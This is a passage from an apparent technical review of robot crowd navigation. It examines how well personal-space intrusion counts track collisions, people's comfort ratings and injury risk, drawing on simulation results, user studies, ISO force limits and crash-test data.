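The distance reward is a useful test because it directly discourages closeness. Compared with the base reward, it lowered intrusions in all four comparisons, but collisions rose in three. For AttnGraph, the increases are small compared with the differences between training runs. MultiSoc's increase in the circle scenario, from 11% to 16%, is slightly larger than those differences, but it is based on only three runs per reward. This is weak evidence that the distance reward causes collisions, but it suggests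 that a designer can't assume that reducing intrusions will also reduce collisions.

The sharpest conflict between the two measures is harder to attribute to chance. In the corridor, AttnGraph's collision rate rose from 27% with the base reward to 37% with the closing-speed reward, and the standard deviation between training runs was only about 2 percentage points for each. Time within 0.45 m of a person fell from 10.9% to 6.6%, so choosing a policy by intrusions alone would have favoured the one that hit people more often.

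### Leaving out failed episodes

Part of this conflict may come from how the researchers calculated the intrusion ratio. They used only episodes in which the robot reached its goal, because failed episodes are often short and end in a collision, which distorts the averages. They reported collisions separately. This is a reasonable way to judge how well a robot avoids intruding on people during successful trips, but it can make a policy that often collides look better than it is, because the episodes it fails are probably the most crowded ones.

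Suppose 60 of 100 episodes are easy, and a robot that completes one spends 4% of its time in the safety zone. The other 40 are hard, and completing one means spending 20% of the time there. Robot A completes all the easy episodes and 30 of the hard ones, so its average over completed episodes is 9.3%. Robot B completes all the easy episodes but only 10 of the hard ones, so its average is 6.3%. If every failure is a collision, robot B collides three times as often as robot A but appears less intrusive.

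In the corridor, AttnGraph completed 59% of episodes with the closing-speed reward and 72% with the base reward. The missing 13% of episodes would have needed an average intrusion ratio of about 30% to raise the lower ratio to 10.9%. That is high even for a crowded corridor, so the missing episodes probably explain only some of the difference.

The researchers noticed a similar effect when they limited how far and how widely the robot could see. In several of the weaker configurations, the robot reached its goal less often but kept a larger minimum distance in the episodes it completed. The researchers suggest that those episodes involved easier encounters.

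Including failed episodes doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* averages its intrusion ratio over all episodes. It compares nine programs that steer a robot through a 12 m square with 20 pedestrians, using 1,250 test episodes. It counts an intrusion when the robot is somewhere a person is about to walk. The two "conformal" programs track their own prediction errors and give unpredictable people more room, as in *SoNIC*.

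| Program | Reached the goal | Hit someone | Ran out of time | Intrusion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 67.8% | 27.5% | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| Conformal, constant-velocity prediction | 96.0% | 3.7% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Conformal, learned prediction | 96.9% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Social force | 15.6% | 21.4% | 63.0% | 3.8% |
| CrowdNav++ | 86.1% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Plain reinforcement learning, with error estimates | 94.1% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
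| Plain reinforcement learning, without them | 92.7% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 10.6% |
| MPC | 73.8% | 25.5% | 0.7% | 11.9% |
| SafeCrowdNav | 89.1% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 14.1% |

ORCA had the lowest intrusion ratio and the highest collision rate. Across these nine programs, the rank correlation between intrusions and collisions is 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. Among the six programs that use reinforcement learning, it is 0.60. The intrusion ratio therefore seems more reliable for comparing similar programs than for comparing very different ones, as in *FLUX*, where the rankings conflict.

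### Whether people prefer less intrusive robots

*Metrics vs Surveys* recorded a real robot moving among people in a laboratory at up to 0.6 m/s. The robot ran through eight scenarios, such as passing someone in a corridor, three times each with different settings. Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France then watched overhead animations of the 24 trips and rated them from 1 to 5.

The raters scored unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and "avoidance foresight", the robot's ability to adjust early and prevent a later collision. They did not rate comfort or perceived safety, and they were watching a screen, with no robot coming towards them.

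The researchers looked for links between the ratings and 11 measurements. The five they name as most strongly linked are average minimum distance, time in Hall's intimate and social zones (measured separately), time to reach the goal and average speed. They don't include time in the personal or public zone. The distance measures correlated with unobtrusiveness, friendliness and foresight, but not with smoothness.

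The researchers counted a correlation as a link only if it reached 0.4 on Spearman's scale and 0.25 on Kendall's, two ways of comparing rankings, and was significant at the 5% level on both. With 24 trips, a Spearman correlation has to be about 0.4 to be significant at that level. A correlation of 0.4 means that one ranking accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. The researchers compared 11 measurements with four ratings, so about two of the 44 combinations would look significant by chance. They also report the strength of each correlation but not its direction, so it is unclear whether people always preferred the robot that kept further away.

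In a second test, the researchers sorted the trips into two groups by their measurements and, separately, by their ratings. They scored how well the two groupings matched on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. Grouping by all 11 measurements scored −0.04. The best subset, which included average minimum distance and time in the intimate and personal zones, scored 0.54. But the researchers found it by trying 2,047 subsets on the same 24 trips, so some of that match is probably luck.

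### Ratings from people in the same room

*RESONATE*, published in November 2026 by some of the same researchers, uses ratings from people who had walked near the robot. Thirty participants, aged 20 to 40 and mostly familiar with robots, took part in 320 runs with eight controllers and eight scenarios. They rated the robot's safety, friendliness, naturalness and avoidance foresight.

The study defines safety as the ability to avoid collisions, near-collisions and intrusions into personal space. Participants were therefore judging the robot's skill, which is not quite the same as how safe they felt. Because the definition includes personal space, it guarantees some agreement between their judgements and distance.

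The researchers report a strong correlation between rated safety and average minimum distance in two scenarios. They give no coefficients, but their published averages are enough to calculate rank correlations across the eight controllers. The table covers seven scenarios because participants did not rate safety in the eighth, where a person deliberately blocked the robot.

| Scenario | Rank correlation between distance and rated safety |
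|---|---|
| Passing one person in a corridor | 0.81 |
| Two people crossing from the same side | 0.79 |
| Three people crossing | 0.57 |
| Narrow turn | 0.52 |
| Overtaking one person | 0.41 |
| Mixed situations | 0.24 |
| Two people crossing from opposite sides | −0.42 |

The two scenarios the researchers highlighted have the highest correlations, and only those two reach about 0.74, the level needed for significance with eight controllers. When two people crossed from opposite sides, the controller with the largest average distance (0.94 m) got the lowest safety rating, 1.9 out of 5, while the one with the smallest (0.64 m) got the second highest, 3.7.

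In the passing scenario, the measured distance between surfaces ranges from 1.80 to 2.30 m, but the corridor for that scenario in *Metrics vs Surveys* was only 2 m wide. The figure must therefore be an average over the whole run, not the gap at the moment of passing, as most readers would probably expect. It depends on where everyone starts and how fast they move, as well as on how close the robot comes.

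In the narrow turn, the controllers using a method called MPPI spent a large share of their time in the intimate zone, yet the plain MPPI controller got the highest safety rating, 4.0. A more cautious controller kept an average distance of 0.83 m instead of 0.50 m but got a lower safety rating, 3.6. It failed in four of five runs because it stopped on the corner just as a pedestrian appeared, and participants gave it 1.0 for naturalness, the lowest possible score. The researchers conclude that people care about more than distance.

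All these rankings are tentative. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the ratings of naturalness in the narrow turn differed significantly between controllers. The robot hit a person in seven of the 320 runs, which is too few to compare intrusions with collisions.

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, asked about comfort more directly. Thirty-two volunteers walked towards a robot in a hallway 3.2 m wide, and a hidden operator steered it around them at 1.4 or 2.8 m/s. The volunteers rated each encounter from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (most comfortable), so the scale mixes comfort with perceived safety.

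The researchers then tested a simple rule that a person is comfortable (4 or 5) if the robot stays at least 1 m away.

| Closest distance | Comfortable | Not comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m or more | 47 encounters | 15 encounters |
| Less than 1 m | 48 encounters | 35 encounters |

A 1 m safety zone would have counted 83 encounters as intrusions, including 35 of the 50 in which the person was uncomfortable. The person was comfortable in the other 48. The threshold would probably do worse with new volunteers, because the researchers chose it after looking at these data.

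Distance was also a slightly weaker single predictor of comfort than projected time to collision. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation with comfort was 0.22 for distance, 0.27 for projected time to collision and 0.21 for robot speed. Projected time to collision is the current distance divided by the rate at which it is shrinking, so it has a value even when the two paths would not quite meet.

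In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should learn a measure from people's ratings of whole trips instead of choosing a formula. They point out that people may accept a fast pass from a robot carrying urgent medical equipment but not from the same robot on its way to recharge. A measure based on a distance threshold would score both passes the same.

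Their data set contains 4,402 rated trips, most of them simulated. Forty-nine people took part, but the researchers kept the ratings of only 22, after excluding people who skipped control questions, contradicted themselves or differed too much from the group. This reduces noise but may also exclude people who really want more or less space than average. A measure learned from the remaining ratings could therefore make people's preferences look more uniform than they are.

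### How simulated pedestrians affect both counts

ORCA pedestrians make half of the smallest change in velocity that prevents a collision and leave the other half to the person or robot they are avoiding. If two people with a radius of 30 cm walk straight at each other, then, roughly speaking, their paths need to be 60 cm apart, so each moves aside by 30 cm and they just miss. When one of the two is a robot, passing this closely produces few collisions but many intrusions.

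The social force model usually leaves more room. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, describe it as a sum of forces:

mass × acceleration = pull towards the goal + Σ push from each person + Σ push from each wall.

The mass and forces are used only to calculate how a pedestrian changes speed and direction, and are not physical quantities. In the usual versions, the push from other people grows as they come closer, so pedestrians start moving away before a collision is imminent. If they respond to the robot in the same way, both collisions and intrusions should fall. The conformal study compared the two models and found that ORCA pedestrians turned more sharply and came closer to one another.

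In a third setting, the pedestrians cannot see the robot, so they avoid each other but not the robot. Intrusions and collisions should both rise, especially for a robot that uses ORCA, which assumes that the pedestrian will do half of the avoiding. In the head-on example, the robot would first plan to move aside by 30 cm and leave the other 30 cm to the pedestrian. When the pedestrian did not move, the robot would plan to cover half of the remaining 30 cm, then half of what was left, and it might not move far enough in time. This probably explains many of ORCA's collisions in the conformal study, where the pedestrians did not avoid the robot.

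To measure how much this setting matters, the researchers in the same study trained one version of their own program with pedestrians who avoided the robot and another with pedestrians who ignored it. They then tested each version with both kinds of pedestrian.

| Training | Collision rate when pedestrians avoid the robot | Collision rate when pedestrians ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians avoid the robot | 0.9% | 49.5% |
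| Pedestrians ignore the robot | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Both versions would look safe in a test where pedestrians get out of the way, but one of them hits someone in half of its episodes when pedestrians don't. Some real pedestrians will be looking at their phones, so the harsher test is more informative. The researchers don't report intrusions for this comparison, so it's unclear whether the intrusion ratio would have revealed the problem earlier.

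*Responsibility and Engagement* (Probst, Wenzel and Dasi, 2025) found a similar effect with social-force pedestrians. A robot that never changed speed or direction moved through a 10 m square with 20 pedestrians. In the typical encounter, the pedestrians did about 99% of the work of avoiding a collision.

In another of their simulations, a pedestrian stepped out of the way of a robot coming from behind, although a real person would probably not have seen it.

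### Whether the agreement survives a different crowd

The conformal study also tested all nine programs in three crowds that differed from the training crowd. In the first, a fifth of the pedestrians could walk at up to 2 m/s. In the second, the pedestrians followed the social force model instead of ORCA. In the third, they walked in tight groups. The table gives the collision rate followed by the intrusion ratio for five of the programs.

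| Program | Standard crowd | Some people rushing | Social-force pedestrians | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 27.5% / 1.1% | 35.0% / 3.0% | 4.9% / 0.7% | 46.7% / 20.5% |
| MPC | 25.5% / 11.9% | 49.8% / 19.7% | 10.0% / 8.6% | 29.8% / 24.1% |
| SafeCrowdNav | 10.9% / 14.1% | 30.3% / 20.2% | 8.7% / 10.9% | 24.3% / 26.8% |
| CrowdNav++ | 13.8% / 6.6% | 26.7% / 12.4% | 7.5% / 6.5% | 18.1% / 9.1% |
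| Conformal, learned prediction | 2.9% / 2.7% | 12.8% / 6.8% | 1.0% / 2.7% | 5.7% / 3.6% |
| Rank correlation, all nine programs | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.77 |

The two counts sometimes rise together. When some pedestrians rushed, CrowdNav++'s collision rate and intrusion ratio both nearly doubled. But when the pedestrians switched to the social force model, CrowdNav++'s collision rate almost halved while its intrusion ratio barely changed. When pedestrians were in groups, ORCA's intrusion ratio was about 19 times as high as in the standard crowd, while its collision rate was only 1.7 times as high. Experimenters therefore can't safely apply the number of collisions per intrusion from one crowd to another.

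Which program is best also depends on whether it is judged by collisions or intrusions. One of the two conformal programs had or tied for the lowest collision rate in every crowd. ORCA had the lowest intrusion ratio in three of the four crowds, including two in which it hit someone in more than a quarter of its episodes.

The rank correlation of 0.77 for groups suggests that intrusions can be quite informative in some crowds. But all four correlations are uncertain because they are based on only nine programs, and an experimenter would have to count collisions to find out whether intrusions were informative in their own crowd.

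### The same pass under two goals

Intrusions and collisions also disagree because they correspond to different goals. Probst and colleagues show this with two measures, responsibility and engagement. Both start from Wenzel and Probst's conflict potential, which is high when two parties are heading straight for each other, and give it more weight as their closest approach nears.

At each step, the program calculates how much conflict there would have been if one party had kept its previous velocity. The difference between this and the actual conflict shows how much that party's change of course or speed helped. Responsibility is the party's share in reducing the conflict, and engagement is its share in making it worse. Any conflict that remains when the two parties are closest counts as unresolved.

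In one simulation, a robot moving at 1 m/s overtakes a pedestrian who walks at 0.5 m/s and doesn't react. The measure tests whether the two would touch, given a radius of 0.5 m for each. The robot gets 100% of the responsibility because it resolves the whole conflict by steering around the pedestrian.

The researchers then increased each radius to 1 m, which adds up to 1 m of free space between the bodies, roughly the edge of personal space. The robot's responsibility for the same pass fell to 64%, leaving 36% of the conflict unresolved. The robot's engagement was zero both times because it never turned towards the pedestrian.

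The robot avoided all contact but only partly respected personal space. Both results are correct, but only the contact figure measures collisions. The 64% is not a probability of being safe, and the researchers say they still need data from real people to know what level of responsibility is acceptable. The pedestrian's score of zero is fine here, since nobody expects people to avoid a robot they cannot see.

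### Training and testing on the same zone

A robot trained with a penalty for entering a zone and then tested with the same zone may improve its score by giving people more room at the right moments, or by taking long detours or waiting until everyone has left.

Designers can make waiting less attractive. Vaglio and colleagues subtract a small amount at every step and give part of it back when the robot moves forward. The proxemic-reward study uses the change in closeness instead of closeness itself:

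reward = −15 × (C now − C one step earlier),

where C is a cost that rises as the robot gets closer to people. The robot loses points on the way towards someone and gets them back on the way past. If it stands still while nobody else moves, it gains nothing.

Without discounting, the gains and losses over a whole episode would cancel out apart from the difference between the start and the end, so a very close pass would reduce the total reward by almost nothing. But training discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so the points the robot gets back are worth slightly less than the points it lost. This leaves a small penalty for time spent near people.

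The proxemic reward led to modest detours. In the corridor, AttnGraph's average path grew from 15.4 to 16.2 m and its travel time from 13.4 to 14.4 seconds. A longer trip lowers the intrusion ratio even if the robot spends the same amount of time near people. But the time within 0.45 m also fell, from roughly 1.5 to 0.8 seconds per trip, so most of the improvement came from spending less time near people. When the researchers gave the proxemic term much more weight, the robot avoided narrow gaps it could have used and reached its goal less often.

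*EmoBipedNav* (2025), which trains a walking robot, reports the same trade-off. A penalty of 0.6 for entering a discomfort zone led to fewer entries but longer trips than a penalty closer to the final value of 0.1.

The conformal study gives the best evidence that training a robot to avoid intrusions can also reduce collisions. The researchers limited the total depth of the robot's intrusions in an episode and tried several limits with the same program.

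| Limit on total depth | Collision rate | Intrusion ratio | Travel time | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 m | 2.8% | 2.7% | 18.5 s | 25.2 m |
| 0.32 m | 5.4% | 5.6% | 13.6 s | 20.3 m |
| 0.48 m | 6.2% | 7.3% | 13.0 s | 19.5 m |

A stricter limit lowered both intrusions and collisions, as it should if intrusions are a good proxy for collisions. It also made the trip take 43% more time and cover 30% more distance. The longer trip explains some of the fall in the intrusion ratio, but the robot's time in the zone also fell, from about 0.95 to 0.5 seconds. The researchers used models from only one training run for this comparison, so it needs repeating.

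A defender of intrusion counts can reply that detours and waiting are easy to spot if researchers also report success, travel time and collisions. This is true of the social force program in the same study. Its intrusion ratio of 3.8% was lower than that of five other programs, but it ran out of time in 63% of episodes. Its average path, 34.6 m, was the longest, so it seems to have wandered around the crowd rather than stood still.

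The reply holds only if readers can see the separate figures. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* combines its measures into one score, weighting safety at 0.40, success at 0.25, comfort at 0.15, smoothness at 0.12 and efficiency at 0.08. Safety has the largest weight, but a 27-point gain in comfort can still offset a 10-point loss in safety.

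Even with separate figures, readers could not detect a robot that had learned exactly where the zone ends. If training penalises every distance below 45 cm, a policy could pass everyone at 46 cm and record no intrusions, no collisions and a normal travel time. Testing the same policy with a 60 cm zone, or reporting its smallest distance from each person, would reveal that it stays just outside the zone.

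## What intrusion counts leave out about injury

A 60 kg robot passes a standing pedestrian at 0.5 m/s and again at 1.5 m/s, and a 1,500 kg car passes at 5 m/s, with a gap of 0.4 m each time. With a 0.45 m safety zone, each pass counts as one intrusion, but a collision would have had very different consequences in each case.

| Pass at 0.4 m | Intrusions | Kinetic energy | Energy absorbed in a collision with a 75 kg person |
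|---|---|---|---|
| 60 kg robot at 0.5 m/s | 1 | 7.5 J | 4.2 J |
| 60 kg robot at 1.5 m/s | 1 | 67.5 J | 37.5 J |
| 1,500 kg car at 5 m/s | 1 | 18,750 J | 893 J |

Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so tripling the robot's speed multiplies its energy by nine. It is only a rough guide to harm, partly because a heavy machine keeps most of its energy after hitting someone. If the machine and the person move off together, the energy that their bodies have to absorb is

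½ × m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × v²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and v is the relative speed. The last column of the table gives this amount. The car has 2,500 times the kinetic energy of the slow robot, but its collision would involve only about 210 times as much absorbed energy, because the car would hardly slow down. Neither figure shows whether the energy goes into a foam bumper or a shinbone.

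The intrusion ratio is even more misleading, because it falls when a robot passes faster. For discs with a 30 cm radius, the slow pass takes about 13 steps of 0.1 seconds inside the zone and the fast pass about 4, although a collision at the slower speed would involve a ninth of the energy.

Even an experimenter who can estimate the collision rate from intrusions needs one more factor to get to injuries:

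injury rate = collision rate × share of episodes with a collision in which someone is injured.

The last factor depends on the machine, the person and how they meet.

### What decides how badly a collision hurts

Injury depends partly on the robot's speed relative to the person. A parked robot has no kinetic energy, but a pedestrian who walks into it at 1.3 m/s can still get hurt. If the same pedestrian is walking toward the delivery robot, which moves at 1 m/s, they collide at 2.3 m/s.

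Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, estimate the largest force in an impact as

peak force ≈ √(m × c) × v,

where m is the mass that strikes the person, c the stiffness of the tissue and v the impact speed. Real tissue does not behave like a simple spring, so the formula is only an approximation. It suggests that the robot would hit three times as hard at 1.5 m/s as at 0.5 m/s, and that padding which made the contact nine times softer would cancel out the difference. The padding would not change the intrusion count.

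The relevant mass is the effective mass, the portion of a body's mass that contributes to the impact. A wheeled robot that drives into someone hits with nearly all of its mass, while a robot arm's effective mass depends on its pose and direction of movement.

The shape of the surface determines how concentrated the force is. A force of 200 N produces an average pressure of 28 N/cm² over a disc 3 cm wide, but about 100 N/cm² over a block face of about 2 cm². A rounded cover and an exposed bracket can therefore cause different injuries at the same speed.

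A person who is free to move gives way and absorbs less energy than one pinned against a wall. Standards call the first case transient contact and the second quasi-static contact, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company. If the person were pinned, the collision would have to absorb all 67.5 J of the 60 kg robot's kinetic energy at 1.5 m/s, instead of 37.5 J, and the robot's motors might keep pushing afterwards.

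Injury results from trapped body parts do not simply apply to free ones. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) reports 720 tests in which a pendulum struck pig feet, which stood in for human hands and could swing away. The impactors had edged or pointed shapes, with effective masses of 3 to 9 kg and speeds of 0.25 to 2 m/s. The injuries differed significantly from those in earlier tests with clamped specimens. They also depended on the exact location of the impact, and the potential for injury was higher on the parts representing fingers and the back of the hand.

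Injury severity also varies with the pedestrian's age and the type of vehicle. *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles* analyses pedestrians hurt on UK roads from 2019 to 2022. The model's coefficients imply that the odds of a severe rather than a slight injury were about 3.3 times as high for people over 75 as for children up to 5, and about 16% higher in collisions with large SUVs than with other cars. An intrusion count gives the same value to a large SUV passing close to an 80-year-old as to a small car passing close to a 30-year-old.

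### Force and pressure limits for robots

The International Organization for Standardization's current standard for industrial robot cells, ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), allows some contact between robots and people. Under power and force limiting, a robot may touch a worker as long as the force and pressure stay below limits for each part of the body. These limits are guidance because they appear in an informative annex, whereas the separation distances are requirements.

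The earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, required that unintended contact not go beyond the onset of pain. According to Behrens and colleagues, its pressure limits for pinching came from a study of 100 volunteers, while its limits for impacts and for blunt surfaces were provisional estimates from the literature.

Behrens and colleagues set out to replace the estimates with measurements. They tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body, though not every volunteer at every place. For pinching, an operator slowly pressed a small block or a foam disc against the skin until the volunteer released it at the first slight pain. For impacts, the researchers swung a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kg at the volunteer, raising the speed in small steps until a blow hurt. These are some of the force limits they propose for blunt surfaces:

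| Body part | Pinching | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Temple | 60 N | 90 N |
| Abdomen | 60 N | 90 N |
| Forehead | 110 N | 150 N |
| Thigh | 140 N | 200 N |
| Back of the hand | 150 N | 250 N |
| Shin | 150 N | 260 N |

The limit for an impact on the shin is nearly three times the limit for the temple, but a simulator that represents people as discs cannot record which one was hit.

The limits are also less strict than "the onset of pain" suggests. Each is the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so about three quarters of people would already feel slight pain at the limit. ISO/TS 15066 used the same percentile for its pinching pressures.

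Contact can cause pain without causing injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that first causes pain, and none of their volunteers suffered even a slight injury. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found a similar gap in 40 men. Average forces at the onset of pain ranged from 24 to 107 N depending on the body part, while the most the men could bear ranged from 90 to 430 N. Counting every contact above a pain limit as an injury would therefore probably overstate injuries, at least among healthy adults.

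The measured thresholds vary a lot between studies. Behrens and colleagues repeated the older pinching test with 11 people and the same type of block, and the older study's thresholds were on average 2.8 times as high as theirs, and almost seven times as high for the abdomen. The new results agreed much better with *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019), which tested 90 Korean men. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which tested impacts on 37 people, also reported results considerably different from earlier ones and attributed this to different contact conditions. If the newer measurements are right, the original pressure limits were much too lenient for some parts of the body.

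None of this applies directly to a pavement. Behrens and colleagues tested healthy people aged 16 to 67 and fastened the tested body part in place, so they could not observe whether a push would knock someone over. ISO 10218-2 also excludes places open to the public.

Another standard, ISO 13482, covers robots that serve the public. In June 2026, a final draft to replace the 2014 edition was in ISO's approval phase. The earlier draft from ISO (2024) covers service robots up to 20 km/h but sets no requirements for robots in road traffic. It leaves self-driving cargo transporters to a separate standard, so it may not cover every delivery robot. It defines a hazardous speed as one that creates an unacceptable risk, so the designer has to work out that speed from a risk assessment. It also tells designers to consider whether data from certain machine-safety standards suit elderly people and children.

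### Robot crash tests

Researchers can't subject volunteers to forces that would injure them, so they crash machines into dummies. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a service robot into an adult dummy and a child dummy at 3.1 m/s. For the child, they estimated a 50% risk of serious chest injury, 20% for the neck and 14% for the head. For the adult, the main finding was a 33% risk of a broken shinbone. If the same robot entered the safety zones of an adult and a child and passed both at the same distance, each pass would count as one intrusion.

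The fall after a collision can injure a person more than the impact itself. Paez-Granados and Billard found that both adults and children risked severe head injuries from hitting the ground. *Impact of Vehicle Steering Strategy on the Severity of Pedestrian Head Injury* reports from simulated car collisions that head injury depends mainly on how the pedestrian lands. Landing on the trunk or limbs rather than head first cushions the head. A simulation that stops before the person reaches the ground would therefore miss part of the harm, even if it logged every impact force.

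Paez-Granados and Billard conclude that reducing the relative speed at impact below 1.5 m/s would bring the risk of impact injuries below 5%. The delivery robot stays under that speed when it hits someone standing still, but in a head-on collision with the pedestrian the relative speed is 2.3 m/s. Braking to a stop before contact would reduce it to 1.3 m/s, the pedestrian's walking speed. Braking late can therefore make a collision much less dangerous without reducing the number of intrusions or collisions counted.

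Crash tests often report the head injury criterion (HIC), which comes from the car industry. It combines the strength and duration of the head's acceleration:

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × ā^2.5,

where ā is the average acceleration between times t₁ and t₂, in multiples of gravity, and the interval is limited to a few hundredths of a second. An acceleration of 60 g for 0.01 seconds gives a HIC of about 280. Doubling the acceleration gives almost 1,600, because the criterion penalises short, violent blows far more than gentle ones.

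The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) is poorly suited to robots. *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015) describes experiments that led researchers to use contact force instead, as a proxy for broken bones. HIC is calculated from head acceleration, so it can be low even when a robot crushes a head pinned against a wall, because the head hardly accelerates. It also doesn't measure injuries elsewhere on the body, such as a broken shin. The same paper describes tests in which a 200 kg robot moving at 2 and 6 km/h hit a child dummy fixed to a wall. The researchers used both head and neck criteria, then converted the results to the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries by severity.

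### Pedestrian injury and impact speed

For cars, researchers can use records of real crashes. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup truck struck a pedestrian aged 16 or over at 5 km/h or more. Most happened in Michigan. Investigators estimated the impact speeds from evidence such as vehicle data recorders and how far the pedestrian was thrown.

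The table gives the speed at which each level of injury reaches a 50% probability. The last column gives the results of the paper's formulas for the car in the opening example, assuming an average pedestrian and a car of typical height.

| Injury | Speed for a 50% risk | Risk at 5 m/s (18 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse | 35 km/h | About 19% |
| Serious or worse | 49 km/h | About 7% |
| Fatal | 68 km/h | About 0.1% |

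The risk of serious injury rises with the pedestrian's age. For the same car at 5 m/s, the formula puts it at about 4% at age 20 and 18% at age 80.

The vehicle's height matters mainly at higher speeds. At 24 km/h, a pedestrian's risk of serious injury is 9.4% for a car of typical height and 10.8% for a typical pickup truck. At 56 km/h, it is 51.8% for the car and 90.5% for the pickup. Taller fronts strike the torso directly and are more likely to throw the pedestrian forward, where the vehicle can run over them. The evidence that the effect of height depends on speed is fairly weak, because the interaction only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.047) and the sample contains just 18 pickups.

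Police are more likely to record severe crashes than mild ones, and one of the two databases deliberately included extra fatal crashes. Monfort and Mueller corrected for this by weighting the crashes to match national injury figures. The weights are estimates, and the crashes were mostly urban. However, the curve for ordinary cars is close to a curve from German data, which makes it more credible.

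According to the paper's discussion, reducing the impact speed from 49 to 40 km/h would cut the risk of serious injury from 67% to 32%. But the formula gives about 53% and 33%, and the paper's own results show a 50% risk at 49 km/h. The reduction is still large, and an intrusion count could not detect it.

### Counting closeness that does no harm

Many intrusions carry almost no risk of injury. A robot has to come within arm's reach to hand someone a parcel, so every correct handover can count as an intrusion into a 45 cm zone. In a crowded lift, a stationary robot may stand 20 cm from three people for half a minute. At 0.1-second steps, the ride adds 300 steps to the time in the zone, about as many as 70 of the fast passes at 0.4 m.

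Some robots have to touch people to do their job. Pandey and colleagues used a robot to carry volunteers playing casualties in a simulated medical evacuation. Each of the 31 volunteers rode six times, at speeds of up to 0.75 m/s. A count based on distance would place the robot inside the passenger's safety zone for the whole ride. The draft of ISO 13482 uses the term "allowed contact" for such cases, meaning contact that the manufacturer permits.

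An experimenter can remove some of these false alarms by ignoring intrusions during a handover or while the robot stands still. But these exceptions need their own rules, because a robot that stops in someone's path can trip them and a handover can trap a finger. Recording the relative speed at each intrusion would be simpler and would keep the evidence for later analysis.

### Harm from outside the zone

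A machine can also be dangerous without entering the zone. A fast car becomes unable to stop in time well before it comes within 45 cm of a pedestrian, and if the pedestrian jumps clear, the intrusion count stays at zero.

The zone also does not account for what the machine is carrying. Suppose the delivery robot passes the pedestrian at 60 cm, which is not an intrusion, and a 5 kg parcel falls 1 m onto the pedestrian's foot. The parcel lands with 49 J, more than six times the kinetic energy of the 60 kg robot at 0.5 m/s. A robot 1.5 m tall that tips over can reach someone more than a metre away. The draft of ISO 13482 treats instability while carrying loads and instability after a collision as hazards separate from the collision.

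People can also hurt themselves while avoiding a collision. Benford and colleagues cite a study of road incidents involving horses, in which 44.5% of the injuries occurred without any impact with the horse. The share is probably much lower for pedestrians near robots, because a frightened horse can throw its rider. But a count of contacts can miss many injuries when the main danger is the reaction.

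The best evidence on such reactions to robots comes from Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Expectable Motion Unit*. They wanted to prevent the involuntary movements, such as flinching or jerking away, that people make when a robot startles or surprises them. Twenty-nine volunteers sat at a tablet and answered quiz questions while a robot arm moved nearby. From time to time the arm approached the tablet and stopped 0 to 25 cm from it. The approach speed was 0.25 m/s in one set of trials and 0.55 to 1 m/s in the other.

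Two people then watched the videos for signs of startle or surprise, including evasive movements, freezing, rapid blinking and raised eyebrows. Volunteers showed significantly more signs at the first approach, which they did not expect, than at later ones. Kirschner and colleagues left out the first approach and calculated how often volunteers reacted at each combination of speed and distance.

They used the results to build the Expectable Motion Unit, a program that slows the arm as it comes closer. Its target was a reaction in at most 15% of approaches. The speeds they tested fit the rule

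speed limit = 0.03 + 1.5 × distance,

with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. Eleven new volunteers then repeated the quiz with the program running.

| Distance from the tablet | Arm's speed | Reactions seen by the first observer | Reactions seen by the second observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.405 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 20 cm | 0.33 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 15 cm | 0.255 m/s | 0% | 5% |
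| 10 cm | 0.18 m/s | 13% | 13% |
| 5 cm | 0.105 m/s | 19% | 14% |
| 0 cm | 0.03 m/s | 25% | 50% |

Kirschner and colleagues report success at five of the six distances, although one observer's figure at 5 cm was above the target. At 0 cm, where the arm stopped about 4 cm from the volunteers' fingertips, the result was a clear failure even though the arm was barely moving. With only 11 volunteers, one or two reactions can change a percentage a lot.

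A 45 cm zone around the hands would probably have counted every one of these approaches as an intrusion, including those where almost nobody reacted. Distance clearly mattered, but only at a scale much smaller than the zone. The strong reaction to the first approach suggests that expectation also matters, which an intrusion count doesn't measure.

The experiments do not show how often a robot startles people from outside a 45 cm zone, because the arm always came close. They also do not measure injuries. A blink is harmless, and someone who flinches while seated at a table is unlikely to fall. The same flinch could be serious for a person on a ladder or an older pedestrian on an icy kerb. To estimate that risk, researchers would need to measure how often people stumble when a robot surprises them while they are walking.

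### When a zone is only a precaution

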